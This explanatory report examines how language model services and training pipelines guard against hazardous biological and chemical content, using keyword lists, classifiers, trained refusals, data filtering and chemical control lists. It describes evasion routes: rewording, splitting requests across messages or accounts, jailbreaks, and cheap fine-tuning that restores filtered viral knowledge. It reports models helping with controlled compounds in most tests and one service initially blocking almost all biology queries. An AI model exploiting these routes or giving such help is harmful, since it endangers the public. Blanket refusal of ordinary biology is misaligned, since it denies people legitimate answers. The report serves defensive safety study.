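# Rule-based filters and trained refusals for hazardous biological and chemical content in language models

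## How a language model service blocks hazardous requests

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Services such as ChatGPT and Claude let people use one through a chat window or sell software developers direct access to it. Most of what people ask these services about biology and chemistry is homework, medicine or ordinary research, but answers to a tiny share of requests could help somebody make a weapon. Companies try to stop these requests by training the model to refuse them and by running separate software that can block a message or an answer whatever the model does. This software costs money, adds delay and gets in the way of working biologists, so companies have a reason to rely on the model's refusals alone. Whether refusals are enough depends on what each kind of check catches and misses.

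Hazardous requests are hard to block because much of the knowledge involved is "dual-use", meaning it can serve both good and bad ends. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives two examples. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with work like this can look much the same whoever sends it, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to disguise a dangerous task as research.

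Developers build four layers of checks around biology and chemistry, but not around locksmithing, which is also dual-use, because the worst case is so severe and because a model might supply the skill that an attacker lacks. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its strongest models, OpenAI treats the model as "High" risk in this field, a level it defines as meaningful help to novices in creating known severe threats. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices fail mostly in the lab, because they lack the hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting that papers leave out. Astra got 55.78% of 322 virology troubleshooting questions entirely right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Answering questions about an experiment is very different from running one, and OpenAI calls the rating precautionary. It also prioritizes biology over chemistry in its testing because a biological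 attack could do more harm.

### The path of one message

OpenAI's service checks conversations for misuse in two stages. The first uses a small, fast classifier, a separate model trained on examples to detect whether a conversation involves biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. Most conversations involve neither, and the check ends there. If a pharmacology student asks how a snake's venom led to a blood-pressure drug, the conversation does involve biology and chemistry, so it goes to a second, slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model classifies the response under a taxonomy of threats, if any category applies, and blocks it if the category is high-risk.

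Companies handle flagged requests differently. When a classifier flags a request to Anthropic's Fable 5 service, the service passes it to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill. If the classifier flags a student's question by mistake, the student still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

Developers also train the main model, with examples and feedback, to decline hazardous requests. "Trained refusal" here means this learned behaviour. A refusal can be partial. OpenAI also trains its models to give what it calls safe completions, which answer the harmless part of a question and leave out the rest.

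The service then checks the answer as the model generates it. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's activations, the internal numbers the network computes to produce each word. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the service stops sending text to the user while it runs a separate check on the output. It either resumes the text or blocks it. The student would notice a pause at worst.

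The last layer acts on accounts over a longer period. OpenAI escalates accounts that pass set risk thresholds to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. It may then increase monitoring, block requests more strictly, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that build products on the model can attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the business's other users.

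OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme gives organisations that pass its checks some dual-use help that the public does not get. OpenAI still monitors these organisations' use and blocks requests in the most dangerous categories.

Account review is more important than its position as the last step suggests. In a report on an earlier set of safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it expects anyone seeking a weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks if not months. OpenAI is likewise less concerned about a single response getting past one layer, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. This reasoning is sensible only if the service tracks an account's requests over those weeks instead of judging each message separately.

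Stacking layers helps only to the extent that they fail on different messages. If a model's refusals miss 10% of hazardous requests and a classifier also misses 10%, then 1% get past both when the misses are unrelated, but 10% do when both miss the same requests, and the second layer adds no protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an overview from an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends safeguards with "uncorrelated failure modes". OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Separate training probably helps, but it can't guarantee independence, since a sufficiently odd request may resemble nothing in either set of training examples.

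### Written or learned, outside or inside

Safeguards against hazardous requests differ in how they are made and where they operate. A person can write a check by hand, or a model can learn it from examples. The check can operate in the service's code or in the model's own behaviour. Discussions of these safeguards often contrast "rules" with "refusals", which conflates the two differences. The Frontier Model Forum classifies safeguards by where they operate. System-level safeguards monitor or restrict inputs and outputs, while model-level safeguards change the model's parameters.

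| | Outside the model, in code | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written** | Rule-based filter: a word list, a character pattern, a lookup in a control list | Practically empty |
| **Learned** | Trained classifier | Trained refusal |

A service can also use a trained classifier, which differs from both a rule-based filter and a trained refusal. The classifier is trained on examples, as refusals are, so it can respond to the meaning of a sentence that was not in its training data. It runs in code outside the main model, as a word list does, so the main model cannot override it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. Even if a jailbreak works perfectly on the main model, the classifier may still block the request. The classifier can also make mistakes, and an attacker can target it directly.

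One cell is empty almost by definition. Companies write instructions in plain language for a model to read before each conversation, but these belong in the bottom row because whether the model follows them depends on its training.

Some real systems don't fit the table's categories exactly. Activation classifiers read the model's internal activations but act from outside the model. OpenAI has trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary that the service can switch on in high-risk scenarios, so the service's code chooses which learned behaviour applies. A classifier also typically outputs a score, which has no effect until someone writes a rule that sets a threshold.

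If a company replaces its word list with a classifier, the check is learned rather than written, but code still enforces it. If the company relies on the model's refusals instead, it loses both the written check and the enforcement in code.

### What a pattern of characters can catch

The weakness of written rules is easiest to see in a harmless example. Suppose a bakery's chatbot has the secret recipe for the house cake on file and must not reveal it. The owner adds a filter that blocks any message matching `cake.*recipe`. This is a regular expression, a formal pattern that a string of characters either matches or does not. It matches any text in which the letters "cake" are followed, at any distance, by the letters "recipe". Software checks for a match by working through the characters, without using the meaning of the words.

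A filter that checks for the words "cake" and "recipe" stops "Give me the cake recipe", but not a customer who asks what the founder used to put in her famous honey sponge, which is the same request without those words. The owner can add "sponge" and "gateau" to the list, but customers can always find another wording that isn't on it.

Fragmentation is splitting a task into parts that each look harmless. For example, suppose a bakery's chatbot has a rule against sharing a recipe. A customer could instead ask how much flour suits a nine-inch tin, which spice goes well with honey, and how hot the oven should be for a dense batter. The chatbot should answer each of these questions, but together the answers come close to the recipe. Better wording of the rule won't help, because no single message contains anything worth forbidding.

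A filter that tests each message separately can miss a request that depends on earlier messages. Suppose a bakery's chatbot uses such a filter to protect a secret cake recipe. A customer praises the cake, chats about opening hours, and four messages later writes "so what's in it?" The filter misses the request because the last message doesn't mention the cake. Testing the whole conversation as one string would wrongly block a customer who orders a birthday cake at the start and asks for a soup recipe at the end, because "cake" and "recipe" both appear in the string.

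The original rule already blocks some harmless requests. It matches "pancake recipe" because "pancake" ends in "cake". The owner can fix this by requiring a space before "cake", but the filter will still block a customer who asks whether anyone can copyright a cake recipe.

Filters for hazardous biology have the same problems, but worse, because the names of dangerous pathogens appear often in news reports, vaccine leaflets and undergraduate textbooks. The Frontier Model Forum says that people can get past automated monitoring by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts, and that the filters may also block a lot of legitimate science.

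It applies those limits to monitoring in general, including systems that analyse meaning as well as keywords. A good classifier would very likely catch the honey sponge question, having learned from many ways of asking for a recipe. If it received only the question about oven temperature, though, it would have no more to go on than the word list had. Rewording defeats a check that compares characters, but any check can fail when a request is fragmented and it receives too small a piece of the conversation. The remedy for fragmentation is to let the check read more.

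### Counting the errors

Several measures are useful for comparing filters. Recall is the share of hazardous items that a filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly blocks. Precision is the share of blocked items that are hazardous. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number between 0 and 1, calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, is close to useless here because if 100 conversations in 10 million are hazardous, a filter that never blocks anything is 99.999% accurate.

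Hazardous requests are certainly rare, so even a filter with low error rates can block mostly innocent conversations. If 100 of 10 million conversations are hazardous (the figures are invented), a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of them. It also blocks about 100,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than one in a thousand blocked conversations is hazardous. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% with the same recall still leaves about 5,000 innocent conversations blocked.

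| Filter | Test material | Hazardous caught | Innocent blocked | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 1% false positives | 100 hazardous, 100 harmless | 90 | 1 | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 90% recall, 1% false positives | 100 hazardous in 10 million | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.002 |
| 90% recall, 0.05% false positives | 100 hazardous in 10 million | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% | 0.03 |

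The first two rows describe the same filter applied to different mixes of material, and F1 drops from 0.94 in the first to almost nothing in the second. Published tests tend to use mixes much closer to the first row, because nobody can label 10 million conversations by hand, so their precision and F1 figures are a poor guide to performance on live traffic. Recall and the false positive rate are better guides, provided the harmless test items resemble the harmless traffic.

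A service can run two checks in a row to block fewer innocent conversations and use less compute. Suppose a fast first check wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations, and a slower second check wrongly confirms 5% of those. Together they block 0.05% of innocent conversations, as in the bottom row of the table, and the slower check reads only about one conversation in a hundred. But two checks also miss more hazardous conversations than one. If each catches 95% of the hazardous conversations it reads, together they block about 90%. Combining a trained refusal with a classifier has the opposite effect. Either one can stop an answer, so together they block more hazardous requests and more innocent ones.

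SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a safeguarded configuration of Astra, and OpenAI published the results. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal (its recall) and 4.7% of the benign ones (its false positive rate). The older GPT-5.6 Sol had a recall of 66.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, so Astra caught considerably more of the requests marked for refusal but blocked benign ones nearly five times as often. The 4.7% rate can't be generalized to all traffic, because benign questions in a biology test are presumably much harder to tell from harmful ones than requests for holiday ideas are.

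Anthropic went further with Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users but judged possible misuse to be worse. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Everyday health questions and classroom biology now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the 85% fall does not show how many hazardous requests the narrower classifier misses.

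### What rules still do well

Services still use word lists partly because a pattern match takes a tiny fraction of a second and needs no second model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that trained classifiers add delay to every response. A written rule also gives the same result for the same text until somebody edits it, whereas retraining a classifier can change its output for text that nobody meant to affect. When a customer complains about a blocked request, an engineer can find the entry that blocked it, which isn't possible in a model with a few billion learned parameters.

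Rules work best on exact, known items, such as a substance's registry number on a control list. They are less suited to a broad category such as "help with something dangerous." For example, if a bakery's owner mainly fears that the chatbot will paste the recipe card word for word, comparing each answer with the card's text takes little computation and is nearly perfect.

These services therefore still use simple written checks in many places. The Forum lists keyword detection as a method of automated monitoring, and all its member companies include automated monitoring in their published safety frameworks. Some developers also check users' locations against lists of sanctioned countries, which requires only a lookup. The thresholds for sending an account to review are also written rules, even where a classifier supplies the counts.

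China has gone furthest in writing keyword lists into official requirements. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires providers that offer generative AI services to the public to check what users type using "keywords, classification models, and other means". According to an appendix of reference methods, the keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. It should cover 17 risks, with at least 200 keywords for each of eight and at least 100 for each of the other nine. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so providers can choose which of the risks most of the keywords cover.

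Much of this comes from an earlier document by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which had the same list size of 10,000 keywords and the same weekly update. As in the 2025 standard, the list size was a recommendation, while checking users' input was compulsory. Under the earlier document, providers were to take measures such as suspending service after three violations in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers choose the number of violations but requires them to announce it.

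The 17 risks are political and social. They include subversion of state power, separatism, extremism, and discrimination by region, age or occupation. Biological and chemical weapons are not on the list, although TC260 did mention them in its general provisions as something for providers to watch. The Chinese requirement therefore provides very little evidence that word lists stop hazardous scientific content, though it is good evidence that regulators like checks they can count and inspect.

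In addition to keyword lists, the standard includes a test of the model's refusals. On samples of at least 300 questions each, the model should decline at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those it ought to answer. Keywords matter most when a model runs on the user's phone or computer. The provider then has to review the model's output with "technologies such as keyword libraries", keep logs, and update the list whenever the device is online. A word list uses far less memory and battery power than a second language model would.

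## Lists of dangerous terms tested on training documents

A keyword list with 10,000 entries can still miss most hazardous text, so recall, the share of hazardous text that a list catches, is a better measure of how well it works than its size. Recall is hard to measure on live conversations, which are private and rarely hazardous. Training documents are easier to study. Researchers can filter the same documents with a word list and with a trained classifier, train a model on what each filter leaves, and test what each model failed to learn.

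Pretraining data filtering removes hazardous documents before a model learns from them. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to continue text from hundreds of millions of documents. Unlike blocking messages, filtering at this stage limits what the model learns. A model that never learned a dangerous subject can reveal little about it, even if a user gets past its refusals. The hard part of both methods is telling hazardous text from harmless text on the same subject.

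### Anthropic's comparison

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared five ways to find and remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the company's training data. The method that needed the least computation was string matching. The team compiled a list of names to treat with caution and scored each document by how often those names occur relative to its length, so a long textbook doesn't score highly just for being long.

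FastText, which takes slightly more compute, learns from labelled examples how strongly single words and pairs of neighbouring words suggest harmful content. It resembles a word list whose entries and weights come from data.

The other three methods use language models. In the first, the team fine-tuned (further trained) a small model on documents labelled harmful or harmless. In the second, it prompted a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to flag documents that matched a written description of harmful content. The third compares two versions of a model, one of which was trained on harmful documents. If that version predicts a new document much better than the ordinary version does, the document probably resembles the harmful ones.

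The team had no labeled documents for scoring these methods, so it generated them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. A version of Sonnet without trained refusals answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. The prompted Sonnet classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned classifier at 0.94.

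Chen and colleagues left the name list out of this ranking because they had designed it to catch only some specific harms. That was fair, since a list that covers part of a field will have low recall over the whole field, but it means the experiment gives no error rate for the list alone. The evidence about the list comes from the next step, where the team trained models on filtered data.

Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole training corpus, so the team used the small fine-tuned classifier for the main scan. The team tested this classifier alone, in parallel with the name list, and followed by the prompted Sonnet classifier. For each filter, they trained a model from scratch and compared it with one trained on the same number of unfiltered documents.

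Adding the name list slightly improved the trade-off between losing weapons knowledge and keeping ordinary science at some settings but not at others. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier was already catching most documents that contained the listed names. This seems likely, because the weapons text used to train a classifier will include many of those names in context.

More surprisingly, adding Sonnet, the classifier with the best F1, gave a model that did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The rise is probably noise, but the combined filter plainly achieved little. Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences between real training documents and the synthetic ones in the test. Model-written answers to exam questions are short, tidy and on topic, while web documents may contain one relevant paragraph among pages of other material.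 They also suspect that a written description captures the idea of harm less well than labelled examples do. The difference of 0.02 in F1 on synthetic text did not predict which filter would work.

They chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. It lowered the model's accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33% reduction. The questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above it:

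(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost about 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Chance is the right baseline, but the loss was 2.9 points, with a margin of 0.4 points on each score, and the unfiltered model knew very little to begin with. General knowledge, science, prose and code showed no significant drop at the chosen threshold. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier can remove some weapons knowledge with little loss of other abilities, but weaker evidence about how much a filter would remove from a model that knew the subject well.

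### A blocklist in front of a classifier

The same month, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported a more detailed test in which a word list sorted most of the documents. The team came from the University of Oxford, EleutherAI (a research group that publishes its models) and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems). The test covered only biology and used "proxy" knowledge, fairly harmless material that stands in for the dangerous kind.

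The blocklist is an ordinary word list of 6,178 terms. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, drafted it by extracting technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had labelled as proxy knowledge, then checking that each term was relevant by itself. The team kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled collection.

A document with fewer than two listed terms goes straight into the training data. In the main phase of pretraining, 91.58% of about 410 million documents passed this way. In a shorter final phase with more scientific text, 90.64% did. The team could either delete the remaining documents, which had two or more listed terms, or send them to a small classifier it had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples.

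On labelled papers not used to build it, the list had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%. Based on the size of that test set, it wrongly flagged about 53% of the harmless papers, most of which were general biology. The same list flagged only 8.42% of web documents. It therefore detects biology very well but often fails to distinguish hazardous biology from harmless work in the same field.

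In a second test, which included web documents, precision fell to 44.02% while recall stayed at 98.21%. The list had already flagged all the web documents in that test, so it couldn't miss any of them, and the recall figure adds no new evidence. Its recall on ordinary web text is unknown because nobody labelled the web documents it let through.

Llama classified about 75,000 of the web documents that the list flagged and labeled roughly 8,500 of them, or 11%, as containing proxy knowledge. If those documents are typical and Llama's labels are accurate, about eight in nine of the flagged web documents were harmless.

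The classifier was meant to recover some of those harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues set its threshold very cautiously, deleting any document with a score above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, it released nearly half of what the list had flagged in the final phase, cutting deletions from 9.36% of documents to 4.96%. With the threshold at 0.5, deletions fell to 2.02% in the final phase and 0.94% in the main one. The 0.94% is about a ninth of what the list flagged in the main phase, which matches Llama's estimate, though the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels. The classifier can also wrongly release documents that the list had correctly flagged.

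O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the differently filtered data to test whether the difference mattered. They first had to fix the WMDP test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions. That is more than Anthropic's unfiltered model scored on its weapons questions. The researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options together and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability.

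| Filter used by O'Brien and colleagues | Deleted in main phase | Deleted in final phase | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| List alone in both phases | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| List alone, then list and classifier | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Chance is 25% in each test. Both filters lowered the model's score to about chance when the options were hidden, but at most halfway to chance when they were visible. Adding the classifier in the final phase spared nearly half the flagged documents from removal without clearly weakening the effect. It also returned the general-knowledge score to the unfiltered model's level. Differences of a point or two between training runs may be noise, so the table doesn't show that either filter is better at removing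 the knowledge.

The crude list did little damage. In EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers say they had expected more harm from deleting around a tenth of the data, and now think filtering too little is the more common problem. That conclusion is sensible for training data, because thousands of other documents teach the same school biology as one deleted by mistake. It doesn't carry over to a chat service, where each false positive leaves someone without an answer.

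The procedure added 0.83% to the compute used for training when both stages ran throughout, and 0.61% when the classifier ran only in the final phase. About half of the larger figure came from generating examples to train the classifier, and running it on the flagged documents took only about 0.25%. Running it on every document would have taken about 3%, assuming that flagged documents are of average length. The list therefore cut the classifier's workload more than tenfold, but this saved only a few per cent of the training compute. Anthropic ran its small classifier on every document, so it needed no list.

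### How long the removal lasts

Deleting documents is of most interest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, because developers cannot rely on outside software to check the models' output. Anyone who downloads a model can also train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tested whether this would restore the missing knowledge. They trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the papers that experts had labelled as proxy knowledge. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, generally fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

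Training on unrelated Wikipedia text made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. A model trained this way still contains the knowledge, and slight changes to its parameters can uncover it, whereas a filtered model contains much less of that knowledge.

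However, a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a paper's abstract with a question about it, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied text together. Filtering is therefore less effective for a model with a search tool, although they point out that a person with the same tool could often find the material without the model.

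The paper supports a weaker claim than the one Casper made in the University of Oxford's announcement (2025), that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The team concedes in the paper that 10,000 training steps "is not a very large amount" and that anybody able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. The team puts more hope in the scarcity of good training material, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. EleutherAI calls the result tamper-resistance rather than robustness, and hopes it will be enough against people with little data.

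Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable data could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter with less than $100 of computing. Their own study, with the UK AI Security Institute, is instead about protein language models, which learn from protein sequences written as strings of letters. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. These models are small and usually open-weight, so filtering has been the main safeguard for them.

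The researchers could select what to remove much more precisely than is possible with web pages, because each sequence in their database is labeled with the organism it came from. They identified viral proteins mostly by checking this label. The broadest filter also removed close relatives of those proteins from other organisms. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without the viral data.

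Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The loss on viral proteins grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved only 36% as much with filtering as without it, compared with 99% for other proteins. The 36% figure is uncertain (95% interval 13% to 60%), and the team trained only one model for each setting.

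The effect also varied by viral family. One family accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's decline in sequence prediction, and for mutations it was the only family in which the researchers could be confident that this model had declined at all. Removing some families had little effect on what the models learned about others, so a narrow filter does little unintended harm but protects only against the viruses it lists.

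Further training on the withheld sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the AI Security Institute's summary of the study, calls filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable". It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish a model's parameters. The protein results weaken that argument considerably, because most of the relevant sequences are public and the scarcity of data that O'Brien and colleagues hope for doesn't apply. These results don't measure danger directly, since causing harm with a viral sequence takes much more than predicting it.

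The label lookup avoided most of the blocklist's mistakes, but the protection didn't last. More accurate sorting can reduce how much harmless material a developer discards, but someone can still put the hazardous material back.

### What a term list can sort

In these experiments, a term list works best for identifying a document's subject. Technical vocabulary is hard to avoid in a scientific paper, so a paper on a listed topic will almost certainly contain at least two of the 6,000 terms. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, this held even after a language model had rewritten papers as lectures, exams and news articles. A list can therefore set aside, with little computation, the nine documents in ten that need no closer look.

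Developers can also use a list of topics to decide what a classifier should cover. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions that the nonprofit supplied AI companies with lists of dangerous biological topics, along with training datasets, for filtering. A classifier needs expert judgment about which subjects matter, and a list makes that judgment easy to record and debate.

A list of terms can't determine whether a document on a sensitive subject is hazardous. A vaccine paper and a paper on making a pathogen more dangerous may share most of their vocabulary but differ in what they claim and how much practical detail they give. Raising the required number of terms from two to five would spare some harmless papers, but mostly short ones. A trained classifier is more likely to tell hazardous papers from harmless ones, although Anthropic's experience with Sonnet suggests that good results on synthetic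 examples alone aren't enough reason to trust one.

The 98% recall is probably close to the best a list can achieve, and recall on live messages should be lower. Nobody wrote those papers to evade a filter, and each contained thousands of words in which two listed terms could appear. A chat message may be only a dozen words long, and its sender may have good reason to leave out the technical names.

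## Control lists for chemicals and DNA orders

Governments and suppliers check chemical exports and DNA orders against control lists. These checks are rule-based filters, like word lists, but they compare molecules and sequences instead of sentences. A chatbot user can avoid naming a chemical, but an exporter has to declare what is in a shipment and a laboratory has to send the supplier the exact DNA sequence it wants, so changing the words achieves much less. The checks still have trouble with unlisted substances, and with listed substances that somebody wants for a good reason.

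### How a treaty lists chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined, has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Its annex lists toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients for making them, in three schedules. Member states must declare certain work with these chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty and can send inspectors.

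Some entries name one chemical, while others define a family by its structure, with a fixed core and several positions where the attached groups may vary within stated limits. One entry for a hypothetical family with three such positions and ten permitted groups for each would cover 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 substances, including any that nobody has made. The entry works much like a regular expression, but matches arrangements of atoms instead of strings of letters. OPCW groups chemicals this way because similar structures may have similar effects, and because nobody could list every substance individually.

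### One substance, many names

The painkiller paracetamol is also called acetaminophen, and it has a third, systematic name that describes its structure. A filter that looks for only one of these names will miss the other two. Registry numbers help because the Chemical Abstracts Service gives each substance a unique one, but it counts slight variants as separate substances, so ibuprofen and its sodium salt have different numbers.

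Customs officers face this problem under time pressure and often without training in chemistry. *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023), from the Stimson Center, a policy research institute in Washington, lists 11 names for one controlled chemical, and others exist. Officers also have to check several control lists that only partly overlap. Deciding whether a substance belongs to a listed family takes time even for a trained chemist.

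Stefano Costanzi, a chemist at American University, has worked for years on automating the check. *Lists of Chemical Warfare Agents and Precursors from International Nonproliferation Frameworks* (Costanzi, Slavick and colleagues, 2020) added molecular structures to the entries of three international control lists. Costanzi's group then built a prototype covering eight lists for the Stimson Center project. The user enters a name, a registry number or a drawing of the molecule. The software converts the entry into a two-dimensional structure, standardizes the structure and looks for a match in its database, so every name that leads to the same molecule gets the same result.

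The prototype can also test whether a molecule fits the definition of a family. The OPCW's database lists known members of each family, so a newly made member would be missing until somebody added it.

The conversion step was the hard part. In tests during 2022 the prototype worked "under the right circumstances", but it converted names and numbers so poorly that testers had to look up substances in other databases first. It also couldn't pick out the chemical from the other text on a declaration form. Structure matching confines the naming problem to the conversion step, where a large enough dictionary of synonyms should solve most of it. Costanzi has since written a new tool, CMF-CW, with its own conversion software, and American University offers it free online. The university's announcement gives no error rates.

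A language model service could run the same kind of check on any substance that a user names, draws or identifies by number, but not on a message that identifies no substance, such as a question about why a reaction keeps failing. This gap is serious because OpenAI's main worry about novices concerns the hands-on troubleshooting skill they lack.

### Unlisted substances and permitted uses

A family entry covers substances its drafters never saw, but only if they vary in ways the drafters anticipated. A molecule slightly outside the definition doesn't match, however similar its effects. Changing the lists is also slow, because governments have to agree. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), the first change to the treaty's list of chemicals came in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, and added three families and one individual chemical. By comparison, China's standard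 for keyword filters recommends updating the keyword list every week.

The treaty's schedules only identify the chemicals that need verification, and OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The definition depends on purpose, as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains. Any toxic chemical that somebody intends for a weapon is a chemical weapon, even if no schedule lists it, but a scheduled chemical is not one if somebody makes or keeps it for a permitted purpose, such as medical research.

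A filter that checks only a molecule's structure can't apply this definition, because the structure is the same whether a chemist wants to detect the substance in drinking water, treat people exposed to it or make it. Longer lists would catch more substances that people could misuse, but they would also stop more people with a good reason to ask.

### ChemGuard-MS

When a molecule doesn't reveal its intended use, a filter can check the requested activity separately. *ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for language models connected to chemistry software or laboratory equipment, using code that runs outside the model. Medicines and new psychoactive drugs make up 88.5% of the compounds in the system's database, so the results apply more to drug control than to chemical weapons.

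The team first tested how 22 language models handle such compounds without the system. It asked each model to identify 100 compounds from records of risky substances and, in a separate conversation, to help make or obtain them. The models mentioned a compound's legal status in 64.9% of their identifications, yet gave substantive help in 74.8% of the second conversations. They helped 73.2% of the time with compounds whose legal status they had mentioned, compared with 77.8% of the time otherwise. This difference could be due to chance (95% interval from 17 points lower to 8 points higher).

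One model mentioned legal status in 85% of identifications and gave help in 96% of cases, while another mentioned it in 81% and gave help in 10%. A model's ability to recognize that a substance is controlled is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will refuse. Some of the help may have been legitimate, since many controlled substances are also medicines.

ChemGuard-MS handles the two questions in separate parts. The part that examines the molecule combines a lookup in official registries with four scores. Two scores measure how closely the molecule resembles known controlled compounds, one by structure and one by physical and chemical properties. The other two predict its effects on a set of human proteins.

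The part that examines the request is a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to sort requests into four classes: descriptive (asking for facts), protective (asking about safety), transformative (asking how to make or change something) and acquisition (asking how to obtain something). Written rules then combine the results, and code enforces the decision. The system allows descriptive and protective requests about any compound, blocks requests to make or obtain a compound that the first part has flagged, and holds a request for human review if the evidence is incomplete.

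#### Testing the scores on the past

A lookup cannot flag a substance that hasn't been listed yet. Shao and colleagues tested whether the similarity scores could flag such substances. They used 132 past cases in which a compound came under US control, some of them on the same day, and for each case they gave the system only the regulatory records that existed before the date of control.

The four scores have different units, so the team converted each into a measure of how unusual it would be for an ordinary compound:

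p = (1 + number of ordinary compounds scoring at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of ordinary compounds)

If 64 of 6,528 ordinary compounds score at least as high as the new one, p is 65 ÷ 6,529, or about 1%. The system adds the negative logarithms of these p-values, so several mildly unusual scores can count as much as one very unusual score. The team set the threshold so the system would flag about 5% of ordinary compounds.

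The two similarity scores could not be calculated for 25 of the 132 compounds because there were too few earlier records. They flagged 90 of the other 107 (84.1%). They flagged 57 of the 58 compounds (98.3%) whose scaffold, the core framework of the molecule, had appeared in earlier records, but only 33 of the 49 (67.3%) with a new scaffold.

The method caught two thirds of the compounds with new scaffolds, which is good given that it has only older examples to compare them with. A plain lookup would have caught none. But these compounds accounted for 16 of the 17 misses. Similarity scores work best on close relatives of known substances, which a well-drafted control-list entry for the chemical family might have covered anyway.

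When the team added the two scores for biological effects, making four in total, the system caught one new compound but missed two it had caught before, so its total fell from 90 to 89. The added scores should have helped, because two molecules can look different and still act on the same protein. But ordinary compounds also got higher combined scores, so the team had to raise the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 5%, and the extra information wasn't good enough to make up for that. Some of the predictions were based on very little data. For one protein, the earliest version of the model had only one inactive compound in its validation set.

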